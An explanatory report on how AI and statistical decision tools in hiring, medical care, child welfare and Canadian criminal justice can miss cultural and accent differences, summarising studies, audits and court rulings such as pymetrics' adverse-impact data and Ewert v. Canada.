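A tool might make this error because it mishears some accents. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) measured how accurately two recent voice models answered spoken questions. OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 answered 6.2% of questions wrong for speakers with a General American accent, 8.8% for Indian English, 10.4% for Spanish-accented English and 11.9% for Mandarin-accented English. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live had a similar gap. The test didn't use job interviews, but a model that mishears part of an interview answer may well score it lower, even if it hasn't learned to associate the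 accent with incompetence.

One test found little accent bias when audio models assessed job candidates. *VIBE* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 audio models, most of them small, on five tasks using recorded speech. In the hiring task, the model acted as a senior HR manager and assessed the speaker's competence, interaction style, cultural fit and appropriate pay. In the others, it wrote a story, suggested hobbies, cast the speaker in a film or served them in a luxury shop. The researchers measured how much the answers differed between accent groups, from 0 for identical patterns of answers to 100 for no overlap. With 406 speakers reading the same paragraph, the average was 12.3 for hobbies and 2.3 for the hiring task, where only one of the 12 models showed a statistically significant accent effect.

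The low figure is encouraging, but it covers only differences among the accents in the test, which were those of native speakers of Spanish, Arabic, Mandarin, French, Korean and Russian. The test included no native English speakers, so a model that rated all six groups equally far below them would still have scored a perfect 0. The passage was also unrelated to any job, which gave the models little reason to vary their reviews, and four of them scored exactly 0. In a second set of recordings, with more sentences but only 24 speakers, seven of the 12 models showed significant but small effects. DeSTA showed the largest effect in both sets, so an employer's choice of tool matters.

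Accents also influence human evaluators. In *To hire or not to hire*, evaluators judged candidates with standard accents more competent and preferred to hire them, even though the evaluators were not native speakers themselves. Accent could outweigh the job's requirements. Models trained on human judgements of speech could easily learn this preference.

### What one vendor recommended

Experiments with a few hundred recordings cannot show what happens to real applicants. Bommasani and colleagues obtained pymetrics' records for December 2018 to December 2022. The records cover about 3.4 million people, who sent 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Pymetrics' software recommended about 58% of applicants for an average position. Employers usually rejected the rest without a person considering them.

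The researchers looked for adverse impact, a markedly lower selection rate for one group. In US practice, a rate is flagged if it is below 80% of the most-selected group's rate and the difference is too large to be chance. Across all applications, pymetrics recommended 58.3% from white applicants, 56.8% from Hispanic applicants, 53.3% from Asian applicants and 52.5% from Black applicants. The lowest rate was 90% of the highest, so pymetrics met the 80% threshold.

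Examining each position separately changed the result. About 10.6% of positions had adverse impact against Black applicants, and these positions received 25.9% of all Black applicants' applications. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% of positions and 14.7% of applications. If recommendation rates in those positions had been equal, about 40,800 more applications from the two groups would have gone forward.

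Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* explains the contradiction with a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Some invented numbers show how this works:

| Position | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Black rate as a share of white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 60 of 100 | 66 of 100 | 110% |
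| Sales | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 100% |
| Finance | 60 of 100 | 36 of 100 | 60% |
| All three together | 180 of 300 (60%) | 162 of 300 (54%) | 90% |

The finance job fails the 80% test by a wide margin, but the three jobs combined pass because the other two narrow the overall gap. The warehouse's higher rate doesn't help someone rejected for the finance job.

In pymetrics' data, dilution probably mattered more than gaps in opposite directions cancelling out. Only 0.5% of positions had adverse impact against white applicants, so there were few large gaps against them to offset the others. When Bommasani and colleagues corrected for the tests that would fail by luck because so many were run, the share of positions with adverse impact against Black applicants fell from 17.6% to 10.6%, so luck doesn't explain all of the position-level results.

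Unequal rates alone do not show that a cultural norm caused them. The games recorded no accents, stories or claims of credit, but norms could still have influenced how people played. Someone from a community that prizes generosity, for example, might share more in a game about trust. Differences in schooling or familiarity with computer games, or the choice of employees used as examples, could also produce the same gaps. The study did not try to separate these causes or test whether the game scores predicted good work.

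Racial categories are a crude measure of culture. An applicant in Mumbai and a third-generation Californian might both tick "Asian", and about 60% of applicants gave no race. A tool could also select applicants from every racial group at the same rate and still have a blind spot. If modest people were equally common in every group, for example, the tool could reject all of them and still pass the 80% test.

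### The employers' case

Employers have good reasons to want structured scoring: every applicant gets the same questions and is held to the same standard, and fatigue and personal connections don't affect the score. Human evaluators are far from neutral, as the accent research and the Belgian raters' treatment of minority applicants show. Neither Rao and colleagues nor Bommasani and colleagues had human interviewers assess the same applicants, so their results cannot show that people would have been fairer.

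Consistency has a drawback when a standard contains a mistake. Suppose an applicant deserves 72 points, the cut-off is 70, and both human interviewers and a scoring tool wrongly take off six points for courteous answers. Her score from the tool is always 66. Her scores from human interviewers average 66 but vary randomly, with a standard deviation of 10. The tool is more accurate because it makes the same systematic error without the random one. Yet she fails at every firm that uses it, while she has about a 34% chance of passing each human interview and an 88% chance of passing at least one of five. The same randomness also lets weaker applicants through and keeps out some strong ones.

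Pymetrics stored each person's gameplay and reused it for applications over the next 330 days, and 42 of its models served positions at more than one company. Among people who applied to ten positions, the software rejected 4% from all ten, more than expected by chance. Bommasani and colleagues compared this with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms. Rejections in that experiment followed the pattern expected if each firm decided independently.

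The researchers also ran 939 applicants through 495 of pymetrics' models. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them, but people do not apply for every job. In a simulation where applicants applied somewhat more widely than they really had, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. If a popular tool scores an applicant's manner wrongly, the same error could lead to repeated rejections, and she would have no way of knowing that they had a common cause.

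Some jobs require a particular communication style. A sales firm may need people who talk up a product, and a helpline needs staff whom callers can understand. Consultants have to tell a clear, brief story as part of their work, but shelf-stackers don't, so a supermarket that scored them on storytelling would be testing how well they interview. Rao and colleagues' models had no job description, so their hireability scores could only reflect a general idea of how a good candidate talks. To defend a style requirement, an employer should be able to name the task that needs it and, ideally, show that people who score well on the style do the task better.

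### Mobley v. Workday and New York City's audits

US federal laws forbid employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, age or disability, but they do not list modesty or indirectness as protected traits. An applicant could still argue that a tool which penalises a style has an adverse impact on people of her national origin. She would need evidence about the whole group, and the employer could reply that the job requires the style the tool favours. Accent is closer to the categories the law protects. The Pulitzer Center's project description states that it would be illegal discrimination by national origin if hiring software understood people with accents less well. However, the Trump administration ordered a review in 2025 of the legal theory behind adverse-impact claims, and Bommasani and colleagues considered its effect on employment law still unclear in 2026.

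*Mobley v. Workday* tests whether a software vendor, as well as the employer, can be liable for hiring discrimination. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in 2023 after more than 100 rejections from companies that used its screening software. In July 2024 a federal court in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 it let the age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. The court did not decide in either ruling whether the software had discriminated, and the claims concern race, age and disability, not how applicants talk. A win for Mobley could still help applicants whose culture shapes how they present themselves, because a vendor's records across many employers are much better evidence of a pattern than one firm's.

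Under New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, employers that use automated tools to make or heavily influence hiring decisions must commission a yearly independent bias audit and publish the results. The audit compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, but the law sets no minimum rate. It also doesn't require audits to compare selection rates by accent, first language or interview style.

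The law has also had limited effect on the disparities it does cover. Bommasani and colleagues report that employers can decide whether their tools fall under it, and that many have published nothing. The city's guidance describes audits that pool a vendor's data from several employers without separating individual positions. In the invented example, such an audit would publish the reassuring 90% and leave out the 60% for the finance job. Bommasani and colleagues recommend auditing each position separately. That would expose more racial disparities, but an auditor looking for a penalty for courtesy would also need to know how applicants had presented themselves, which selection rates don't show.

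## What happens when AI systems make or advise on care decisions?

Care decisions seldom have an independent check, such as the sales totals that some employers can use. Nobody can look up afterwards whether a robot should have comforted the child before the grandfather, or whether the family should have heard a diagnosis before the patient did. Researchers instead compare AI systems with what people in a country prefer, what its doctors do or what its official guidelines recommend.

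### Whom should a robot help first?

A care-home robot must choose between running a therapy session for three residents with dementia and running it for one resident elsewhere in the building, and whoever misses it risks severe distress. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (Ng and Kasneci, 2026) tested language models on nine such choices, with the models making decisions for a robot. Three choices set a larger group against a smaller one, three a younger person against an older one, and three a higher-status person against a lower-status one, such as a chief executive and a homeless patient who both need rehabilitation. The scenarios came from care, education and public services.

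The benchmark was the Moral Machine Experiment, an online study in which 2.3 million people made about 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare in a fatal crash. In all four countries that Ng and Kasneci chose, people on balance favoured larger groups, the young and those of higher status, but the strength of these preferences varied. Scores for each preference run from 0 for the country where it is weakest, among the 117 ranked, to 1 for the country where it is strongest. For sparing the larger group, the United States scores 0.68 and Japan scores 0. Japanese participants still preferred to save more people, but less strongly than participants in any other ranked country.

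GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, Mistral Large and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite answered in English for the United States, Chinese for China, Japanese for Japan and Spanish for Mexico. Each model gave 100 answers for every combination of nine scenarios, four countries and four kinds of prompt, for a total of 57,600 decisions.

A model's share of choices and a Moral Machine score have different units, so Ng and Kasneci compared only the order of the countries, using a statistic called Kendall's tau (τ). It takes every pair of countries and checks whether the one with the stronger human preference also has the higher share of model choices. If C pairs are in the right order, D are in the wrong order and T are tied, then

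τ = (C − D) / (C + D + T).

Here is an invented example with four countries:

| Country | Human preference for the larger group | How often the model picks the larger group |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 95% |
| B | 0.5 | 80% |
| C | 0.3 | 85% |
| D | 0.1 | 60% |

Four countries make six pairs. Only B and C are in the wrong order, so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. A perfect order would give 1 and a complete reversal −1. A model that always picked the larger group in every country would have six ties and a τ of 0.

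Across all 864 pairs in the study, τ was 0.086, so the models put only about 74 more pairs in the right order than in the wrong one. Mistral Large scored 0.315, clearly better than Gemini (0.069), GPT-4o (0.009) and DeepSeek (−0.051). GPT-4o scored low largely because of ties. In 83% of its results on larger and smaller groups, compression was so extreme that the country made no difference, mostly because GPT-4o always chose the larger group.

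Ng and Kasneci report that 31% of the models' results were well calibrated in English and 32% in Spanish, compared with 19% in Chinese and 17% in Japanese. But a result counted as well calibrated only if it had the right order relative to other countries and favoured the larger, younger or higher-status side at least half the time. The second condition is harder to meet for China and Japan, where these preferences are weaker and the target shares are therefore lower. On order alone, the study's counts give 39% for the United States, 40% for Mexico, 37% for China and 44% for Japan, so the advantage for English and Spanish disappears. In Chinese and Japanese, the models' preferences were often weaker, as they should have been, but moved so far that they favoured the opposite side.

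Naming the country in the prompt did not help on average, as τ stayed at about 0.051. Also asking the models to reason step by step lowered τ to −0.079. With reasoning, the share of results in which all 100 answers agreed fell from 59% to 27%, but the new variation often ran in the wrong direction. Adding a description of local tendencies raised τ to 0.319, but the prompt then partly gave away the answer, because the descriptions followed the benchmark. One example was that people in a country often favor the larger group but sometimes the smaller one. Even with these descriptions, GPT-4o did no better than with the plain prompt. In the dilemmas about group size, the share of results in the right order fell from 46% to 25%.

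The choice of model could matter more than the country. In American status dilemmas, DeepSeek chose the higher-status person about 3% of the time, while Gemini did so 90% of the time. GPT-4o usually put a homeless patient before a chief executive, but put a celebrity before an ordinary traveller when both needed a new ticket. A later section discusses whether a robot should ever follow a local preference for high-status people.

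The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. A bigger worry is that the benchmark is based on choices about crashes. Someone who would save a child before an old man in a crash may do so because the child has more years left to lose, but nobody loses years of life when a robot chooses whom to comfort for an evening. Ng and Kasneci assume that the ranking of countries carries over from crashes to care, and acknowledge that they cannot verify this. Option A was also always the larger, younger or higher-status side, so a habit of picking the first option could look like a moral preference. The study's check for this subtracted the same amount from every share, which could hardly have changed the ranking. The study is good evidence that these models were erratic, but weaker evidence about what people in Japan or Mexico would want from a robot.

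### Who hears the diagnosis, and who decides?

Doctors in different countries follow different norms for delivering bad news. Shailya, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026), in *Building a Cultural Perspective on Doctor-Patient Conversations*, describe a study of 109 physicians in four countries. Those in the United States were more likely to tell a patient directly about leukaemia, while those in India, Argentina and Brazil more often broke the news in stages or told a relative first. Families in Taiwan often prefer that a child not learn of a terminal diagnosis, according to *Cultural, Religious, and Spiritual Influences on Communication in Pediatric Palliative Care*.

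*Empowering Patient Autonomy* points out that Western patients, like Asian patients, usually consult other people about care decisions, including relatives and friends, and that much of the difference between the two groups may lie in theory and institutions. The contrast between Western patients who decide alone and Asian patients who decide as families is therefore easy to exaggerate. *Advance Care Planning in Multicultural Communities* reports that official guidance in New South Wales tells staff to find out whether each patient wants to decide alone, decide with others or hand the decision over. A good adviser has to notice what the individual patient wants, whatever is usual where the patient comes from.

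In *CCBENCH*, Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models notice which cultural norms a user follows and adjust their health advice to suit. They invented 60 users from six backgrounds (Afghan, Burmese, Chinese, Māori, Nepali and Vietnamese). Some users followed norms such as deferring to elders, while others from the same background rejected them. Each user had 18 earlier chats with an assistant, which revealed these habits without naming a culture. The models then answered 52 health questions, and GPT-5.2 checked each reply against a list of adjustments that would suit the user.

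After reading the chats, GPT-5.2 made 6.5% of the adjustments suited to users who followed a norm and 51.7% of those suited to users who rejected one. Without the chats, the figures were 3.5% and 47.3%. Its ordinary answers already suited many people who reject traditional norms, and the chats changed little. When the prompt stated the user's norms, GPT-5.2 still made only 22.2% of the adjustments for norms the user followed. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, made 26.7%.

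The low percentages probably make the models look worse than they are. A sensible answer about a skin rash may have no reason to mention who makes decisions in the family, yet it could lose points for not doing so. No doctor took the test, so nobody knows what a good score would be. The scoring model also agreed with each of two human checkers only 62% to 64% of the time, though the humans agreed with each other only 74% of the time. The comparison between answers with and without the chats is more reliable, because both sets were scored by the same model using the same checklist. It suggests that a user who has repeatedly mentioned deferring to her elders will get much the same advice as someone with no chat history.

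Doctors in one country also disagree among themselves. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) gave 25 US-based physicians and 12 models 50 dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options, such as holding a psychiatric patient against their will or discharging them. In a typical case, the physicians' disagreement was equivalent to an 18 to 7 split. A typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases, and the models were no less consistent on the cases that divided the physicians more.

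Most of the models' priorities fell within the physicians' range, so their advice was not unusual by American standards. The survey asked each physician only once, so it can't rule out that an individual physician is as consistent as a model. But everyone who consults the same model receives the same judgement, while the patients of 25 doctors receive a range. A hiring tool shared by many firms creates the same problem.

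Chandak and colleagues scored each option by whether it promoted patient autonomy, benefit to the patient, avoidance of harm or justice. These are the standard principles of Western medical ethics, and other traditions may not separate them in the same way. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) describes fairness in Confucian ethics as harmony in relationships, and notes the Islamic practice of *shura*, in which family, physicians and patient consult one another. A dilemma that sets the patient's wishes against other considerations leaves little room for a decision the family is supposed to reach together.

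Local ways of talking to a doctor can also disappear from the data before anyone tests a medical tool. Real consultations are confidential, so developers of software that writes doctors' notes often rely on conversations invented by a language model. Shailya and colleagues found that patients participated more in real Indian consultations than in American ones, while the doctor kept tighter control. The invented Indian consultations drifted towards the American pattern, with doctors who explained too much and patients who were uniformly confident and grateful. A note-taking tool could do well on these conversations and still mishandle a real patient whose answers wander. The number of errors this causes in medical notes is unknown.

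### American guidelines in a French hospital

Professional norms differ between countries even where the medicine is the same. For a suspected stroke, American protocols favour a quick CT scan to rule out bleeding, while French ones favour an early MRI scan, which shows more about the cause. For *Cultural bias in large language models' ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines*, Bazerbachi, Bentegeac and colleagues (2026) invented 30 cases for which an American medical society and one from France, Britain, Canada or Europe as a whole gave conflicting advice about a scan.

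When the prompt named no guideline, OpenAI's o3, France's Mistral Large and China's DeepSeek R1 each followed the American advice in 27 of the 30 cases. In French, they followed it in 24 to 26. An American answer is a reasonable guess when a question in English mentions no country. It is harder to defend when the question is in French, and harder still when the prompt names a different guideline. The researchers tested that too:

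| Model | Correct on a named American guideline | Correct on a named non-American guideline | Same, with web search | Same, with the full text attached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77% | 37% | 80% | 90% |
| Mistral Large | 80% | 30% | 63% | 80% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 87% | 30% | 50% | 87% |

The models could apply foreign guidelines when given the text, so they mostly did not know those guidelines or could not recall them. Hospitals that know which guideline they follow therefore have a simple remedy, which is to give the model the text. For everyday norms, Eriksson and colleagues could not tell whether a model lacked the knowledge or failed to use it. Families also rarely have a document they could give the model that explains who should hear a diagnosis first.

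These models date from before May 2025, and web search had already closed most of o3's gap. But the problem extends beyond brain scans. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) cites a study in which ChatGPT failed to give reliable, country-specific advice on colorectal cancer screening. *Ethical Risks of Large Language Models in Medical Consultation* (2026) tested eight models on 986 questions based on Chinese rules for reproductive medicine and judged the models too unreliable to counsel patients unsupervised. Testing whether a medical model gives the same answer in every language may therefore reward mistakes, because the correct answer sometimes depends on where the patient is.

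### What would the patient have wanted?

When a patient can no longer decide, relatives usually try to choose as the patient would have chosen. They often guess wrong, and many find the responsibility very stressful. In 2014, the ethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical tool to help them. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, the tool would use surveys of many people about hypothetical treatments, along with a patient's traits such as age, education, ethnicity and religion, to estimate what that patient would want.

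*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) presents the first patient preference predictor trained by machine learning. Using survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland, it predicted whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. The best of its three versions was right 70.6% of the time, and all three were more accurate than the participants' own partners. How impressive that accuracy is depends on how many participants wanted resuscitation. If 65% did, for example, a tool that answered "yes" for everyone would be right 65% of the time.

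Predicting a patient's preferences from their group alone ignores the minority in that group, just as a majority vote ignores dissenting annotators. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* describes the objection that such predictions threaten a patient's autonomy, because the decision should reflect the patient's own values rather than those of people who share their race or age.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) answer this objection in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* by defending a language model fine-tuned on data by or about the individual patient. Nobody has yet completed and tested a full version. Starke and Jox, critics who later helped develop the Swiss predictor, doubted that a model could follow the personal reasoning behind a patient's wishes. Earp and colleagues reply that relatives make mistakes too and that only experiments can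 show whether the model or relatives are more accurate.

An unconscious patient cannot confirm a prediction, so researchers can test these tools only on people who can still answer, usually with hypothetical cases. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* states that about 30% of patients change their preferences about end-of-life care in ways that are hard to predict. Even a tool that perfectly captured what a patient said last year could therefore be wrong today.

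A more basic cultural assumption is that the patient's own choice should decide treatment. Someone who expects her children to decide may have no firm view on resuscitation but clearly want her family to be in charge. A tool that offers only "resuscitate" or "do not resuscitate" cannot record that wish, however accurate it is. There is also little evidence about how well such tools would work in other countries. Earp and colleagues cite an argument that models for China would need knowledge adapted to Chinese medical practice. Research on withdrawing life support after brain injury is also scarce outside North America and Western Europe, according to *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments*, although practice varies even within multiethnic societies.

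Earp and colleagues welcome a suggestion that would avoid much of this difficulty. The model would draft a person's instructions for future care while they are still well, and the person would correct the draft, with their family if they wished. They could, for example, replace the predicted treatment choice with an instruction that their daughter should decide.

### A friend's low mood, in English and Chinese

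Norms about seeking help affect mental health advice, and a model may pick them up from the language of a question alone. In *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, Jia, Lam and Wang (2026) gave GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 a message from a friend who had no energy and found it hard to concentrate. They wrote the prompt in English or Chinese and told the model to answer as someone who had grown up in the United States or in China would. The model then rated from 0 to 100 how depressed the friend was and how likely it would be to recommend a therapist. They ran each combination 100 times.

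GPT-4o rated the friend's depression at 68.2 in English and 66.7 in Chinese. Repeating a prompt 100 times can make such a small difference statistically significant, but it hardly matters to a patient. The recommendation scores differed more, at 81.2 in English and 72.3 in Chinese. The assigned culture did not affect GPT-4o's recommendation, but its depression ratings were about two points higher for China than for the United States.

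DeepSeek reacted much more strongly. It rated the friend's depression at 62.9 on average in English but at exactly 40 every time in Chinese. The published averages imply these scores for its likelihood of recommending a therapist:

| Language of the prompt | Answering as an American | Answering as someone from China |
|---|---|---|
| English | 73 | 67 |
| Chinese | 56 | 36 |

The lower scores may come from accurate imitation. The prompt asked for an answer typical of people from a certain background, and Jia and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which Chinese–English bilinguals had more positive attitudes towards mental health issues when they read about them in English. If people in China are more reluctant to suggest a therapist, a model that scores 36 may have described them correctly. But a person who asks a chatbot about a struggling friend wants advice, and a chatbot that accurately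 copies other people's reluctance could discourage someone from getting help.

The depression ratings are harder to excuse. The friend and the symptoms were the same in both languages, so DeepSeek's scores of 63 and 40 cannot both be right. The English score is not necessarily the better one, since two short sentences about energy and concentration are weak evidence of depression. Jia and colleagues tested a single message on two models from 2025, and they caution that the differences may not matter in practice. Their result still gives bilingual users a reason to ask important questions in both languages.

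### When does "neglect" mean poverty, or an aunt?

Child welfare agencies decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. "Neglect" can cover anything from inadequate housing to poor hygiene (Medical Xpress, 2022). Inadequate housing may mean that a parent does not care or cannot afford anything better, and the word "neglect" can go into the file in either case.

Caseworkers can also apply the word to families who raise children differently. Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander families treat child-rearing as a shared responsibility of the wider kin group, as Wanganeen, Krakouer and Bromfield explain in *Child Protection Risk Assessment and Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Children*. A child who spends most of the week with a grandmother may have several devoted carers. But a caseworker who expects two parents in one house may record an absent mother, just as the file on the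 nine-year-old may leave out the aunt next door. Software trained on such files will learn the caseworker's interpretation.

The best-studied system of this kind is in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. Since August 2016, a statistical model has helped call staff there decide how to respond to reports, according to the county's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. The highest-scoring reports go to investigation by default, but the score does not determine the decision, as Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2022) explain in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protective Services*.

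A Carnegie Mellon University team examined the tool's first years and found that it flagged a disproportionate number of Black children for a "mandatory" neglect investigation, compared with white children, the Associated Press reported. The political scientist Virginia Eubanks had earlier criticised the tool in *Automating Inequality*, arguing that a model built on records of public services exposes families who depend on those services to more scrutiny than families who can pay privately.

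Allegheny County replied that both the press article and Eubanks's account contained inaccuracies. Its stronger reply rests on its *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023), which found that racial differences in outcomes had shrunk since the county introduced the tool and changed related policies, and that the difference in removals from home may have disappeared. The county adds that these findings closely match those of a study by Rittenhouse and colleagues and a randomised trial of a similar model in Colorado. This agreement is less independent than it seems, because Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan led the development of the Allegheny tool, but a randomised trial is strong evidence.

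The critics and the county can both be right, because they make different comparisons. Suppose that before the tool, staff investigated 50% of reports about Black children and 38% of those about white children, a gap of 12 points. If the tool's flags differ by 20 points, the tool looks worse than the staff. But if staff overrule enough flags to narrow the gap to 8 points, final decisions are more equal with the tool than without it. The title of the Carnegie Mellon team's longer analysis, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduced Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, fits this account.

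A smaller racial gap does not show that neglect has been identified correctly. Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) attributed the narrower gap in cases to an increase in cases opened for white children. This could mean that the county had found more white children who needed help, or that it had begun to treat more poor white families as neglectful too. The evaluation also found no evidence that the tool had made individual call screeners more consistent.

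Australian researchers warn that models trained on past cases may reinforce the heavy surveillance of Indigenous families, according to Scimex's *AI based risk predictions for child protective services may reinforce Indigenous disadvantage*. The warning is plausible because families an agency watches closely will have longer files, and a model may treat a long file as a sign of danger. Developers have built predictive models for Australian agencies, but *Who is analysing what*, a review of the research, found no empirical studies of how such models affect Indigenous Australians.

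Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024*, a commentator's analysis of American figures, disputes the view that neglect findings mostly reflect poverty or cultural misunderstanding. It calls this view an ideology and argues that it has changed how agencies report and screen cases. If so, a fall in recorded neglect could mean that agencies are missing children who need protection. In Australia, the official Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Health Performance Framework lists unstable housing, family violence, substance use and a lack of culturally safe services among the causes of the high number of First Nations children in the system. Some of these problems endanger children whatever their community's norms. A tool that ignored every sign of hardship would no longer flag poverty as neglect, but it would also miss some children in danger.

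## Can AI systems apply legal standards that depend on culture and circumstance?

In 2000 Jeffrey Ewert, who was serving life sentences in Canada for murder and attempted murder, began to complain about the tests that prison staff used to assess him. Ewert is Métis, a member of one of Canada's Indigenous peoples. Psychologists had developed and checked the tests mainly on non-Indigenous people, and he argued that no research had shown the tests to be valid for prisoners like him. The Supreme Court of Canada ruled partly in his favour in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018).

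Ewert challenged five tools. One, the Hare Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, assesses psychopathy, but staff also use it to judge the risk of reoffending. The other four assess the risk of violent or sexual reoffending. The tools predate modern AI, but they are also decision systems. The prison service used their results when it set Ewert's security level, refused him escorted absences and decided whether to recommend parole.

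At trial, the psychologist Stephen Hart testified that the tools probably worked differently for Indigenous people, but he could not say whether the bias was small enough to tolerate or profound. A 2013 study suggested that the psychopathy checklist predicted reoffending by Indigenous prisoners, but Hart gave it little weight, partly because the sample was small. The government's expert, Marnie Rice, testified that the tools were valid and free of cultural bias, but the trial judge found her evidence of little help. The courts therefore had good reason to suspect an error but did not know how large it was.

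An appeal court had ruled that Ewert had to prove that the tools were likely to give false results. Seven of the nine Supreme Court judges disagreed. Canadian law requires the prison service to take all reasonable steps to keep its information about prisoners "as accurate, up to date and complete as possible". The service had known of the concern since 2000 and could have researched it, but did not. It had therefore broken the law, whether or not the tools were accurate. The government argued that the tools were useful because they were more objective than a clinician's opinion, but the court took this as a further reason to check them.

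The court let the service keep using the tools if it researched whether and how far they worked differently for Indigenous prisoners. Depending on the results, the service might then have to adjust the tools or stop using them. The court did not find that the tools overestimated the risk from Indigenous prisoners, and it pointed out that a biased tool could also underestimate risk and endanger the public. It rejected Ewert's constitutional claims because he lacked the proof those claims required, and it left all past decisions about him in place. The two dissenting judges thought the law only required the service to record test scores correctly.

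The ruling matters for blind spots because it makes the institution responsible for looking. A prisoner cannot run a validation study from a cell.

### After the ruling

Six years later, Canada's prison ombudsman wrote in an annual report (Government of Canada, 2024) that the prison service still had no validated tool developed for or by Indigenous people, and no date for one. Indigenous-led researchers linked to the University of Regina had told the service what developing such a tool would require, but the ombudsman saw no concrete plan to act on their proposal.

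The service commissioned outside academics to review 91 studies of 22 risk tools. Most tools met the minimum standard of statistical validity, but most also predicted less accurately for Indigenous people. None took account of culturally relevant factors. Tools performed worst for Indigenous people when they relied on facts a prisoner cannot change, such as the number of past convictions.

Some individual tools do better. Public Safety Canada's *Evaluation of Risk Assessment Tools for Indigenous Individuals* summarises a study of 653 Indigenous and 1,560 white men convicted of sexual crimes. The researchers calculated the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender had scored higher than a randomly chosen non-reoffender, which is 0.5 for a tool that does no better than chance. They also compared predicted and actual rates of reoffending. For Static-99R, a revised version of one of the tools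 that Ewert challenged, the probability was 0.66 for Indigenous men and 0.72 for white men, and the predicted rates for Indigenous men were about right. For the similar Static-2002R, the probability was only 0.61 for Indigenous men, and the tool overestimated how many would reoffend, though that result is based on 101 men.

The researchers concluded that Static-99R showed no cultural bias. The predicted rates support that conclusion, but the tool sorted Indigenous men by risk somewhat less well. All the men in the study had already been classed as high-risk or high-need, so the results may not hold for other prisoners.

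The prison service's own Custody Rating Scale, which helps set a new prisoner's security level, was not part of Ewert's case. Federal auditors reported in 2022 that Indigenous and Black prisoners went to higher security levels at twice the average rate, and that nobody had validated the scale since 2012, according to the Government of Canada's *Systemic Barriers*. The service has since said that research in 2023 found the scale valid for predicting the behaviour of Indigenous men and women (Government of Canada, 2024). The ombudsman still wants independent experts to test it.

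Indigenous women have tried to bring a class action over the scale, alleging that it overstates the risk they pose. In March 2025 an appeal court upheld the refusal to certify the action but let the lead plaintiff amend her claim, as Schofield (2025) reports in *Federal Court of Appeal decision keeps class action alive*. Predictive validity alone would not answer their complaint. If a scale added ten points to every Indigenous woman's score, those with higher scores would still cause more trouble than those with lower scores, so the scale would remain valid in that sense while sending too many Indigenous women to maximum security.

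### One life story, two uses

Canadian judges have a separate duty, under the Criminal Code and a 1999 ruling, *R. v. Gladue*, to consider the background factors that affect Indigenous people, and their different cultural values and world views, when sentencing them. The aim is a fit sentence for each person, which may differ from the usual one. The duty exists partly because Indigenous people are overrepresented in prison. They make up 4 to 5% of Canadian adults but 32 to 33% of federal prisoners, according to Department of Justice figures quoted in *Indigenous offenders need a new path to justice* (Sinclair, 2026).

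Suppose a 24-year-old man is awaiting sentence for robbery. His parents grew up in residential schools, the boarding schools that separated Indigenous children from their families. He spent his childhood in foster care and was first convicted at 15. A risk tool counts the early conviction against him because people with early convictions reoffend more often. The judge may consider him less blameworthy because of the events that led to that conviction, and may think a programme in his community would do more good than prison.

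Both conclusions can be correct, because the tool estimates how likely the defendant is to offend again and the judge also has to decide what he deserves. But if the judge sees only the words "high risk", the defendant's childhood will have raised his score without counting in his favour.

Considering Indigenous circumstances does not always mean a lighter sentence. Policy Options' *Indigenous sentencing law in Canada has come full circle* (2026) describes the Cope ruling, which held that Indigenous victims matter in sentencing as well as Indigenous offenders. If an Indigenous man robbed his own cousin, the judge would have to consider what both of them need from their community, and a score for one person cannot help much with that.

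### How danger becomes rearrest

To build a risk tool, a developer collects records of released people, with details such as age and convictions, and checks what happened to them over the next few years. The tool then learns which details went with a bad outcome. Courts want to know who will commit another crime, but many crimes never come to light, so developers often measure rearrest instead.

Whether someone is rearrested depends on the police as well as on the person. In a hypothetical example, a prison releases 1,000 people into each of two neighbourhoods, and 300 in each commit another crime. Police arrest 60% of those who reoffend in the first neighbourhood and 30% in the second, so 180 people are rearrested in the first and 90 in the second. A tool trained on these records will rate people in the first neighbourhood as twice as likely to reoffend, at 18% against 9%, although the true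 rate in both is 30%. If the developer tests the tool against later rearrests, its predictions will look accurate.

Social norms affect arrest records most for minor offences. Whether a group of young men talking loudly on a corner counts as a disturbance depends on what neighbours and officers consider normal. A community that socialises outdoors can therefore have more arrests than one that does the same things indoors.

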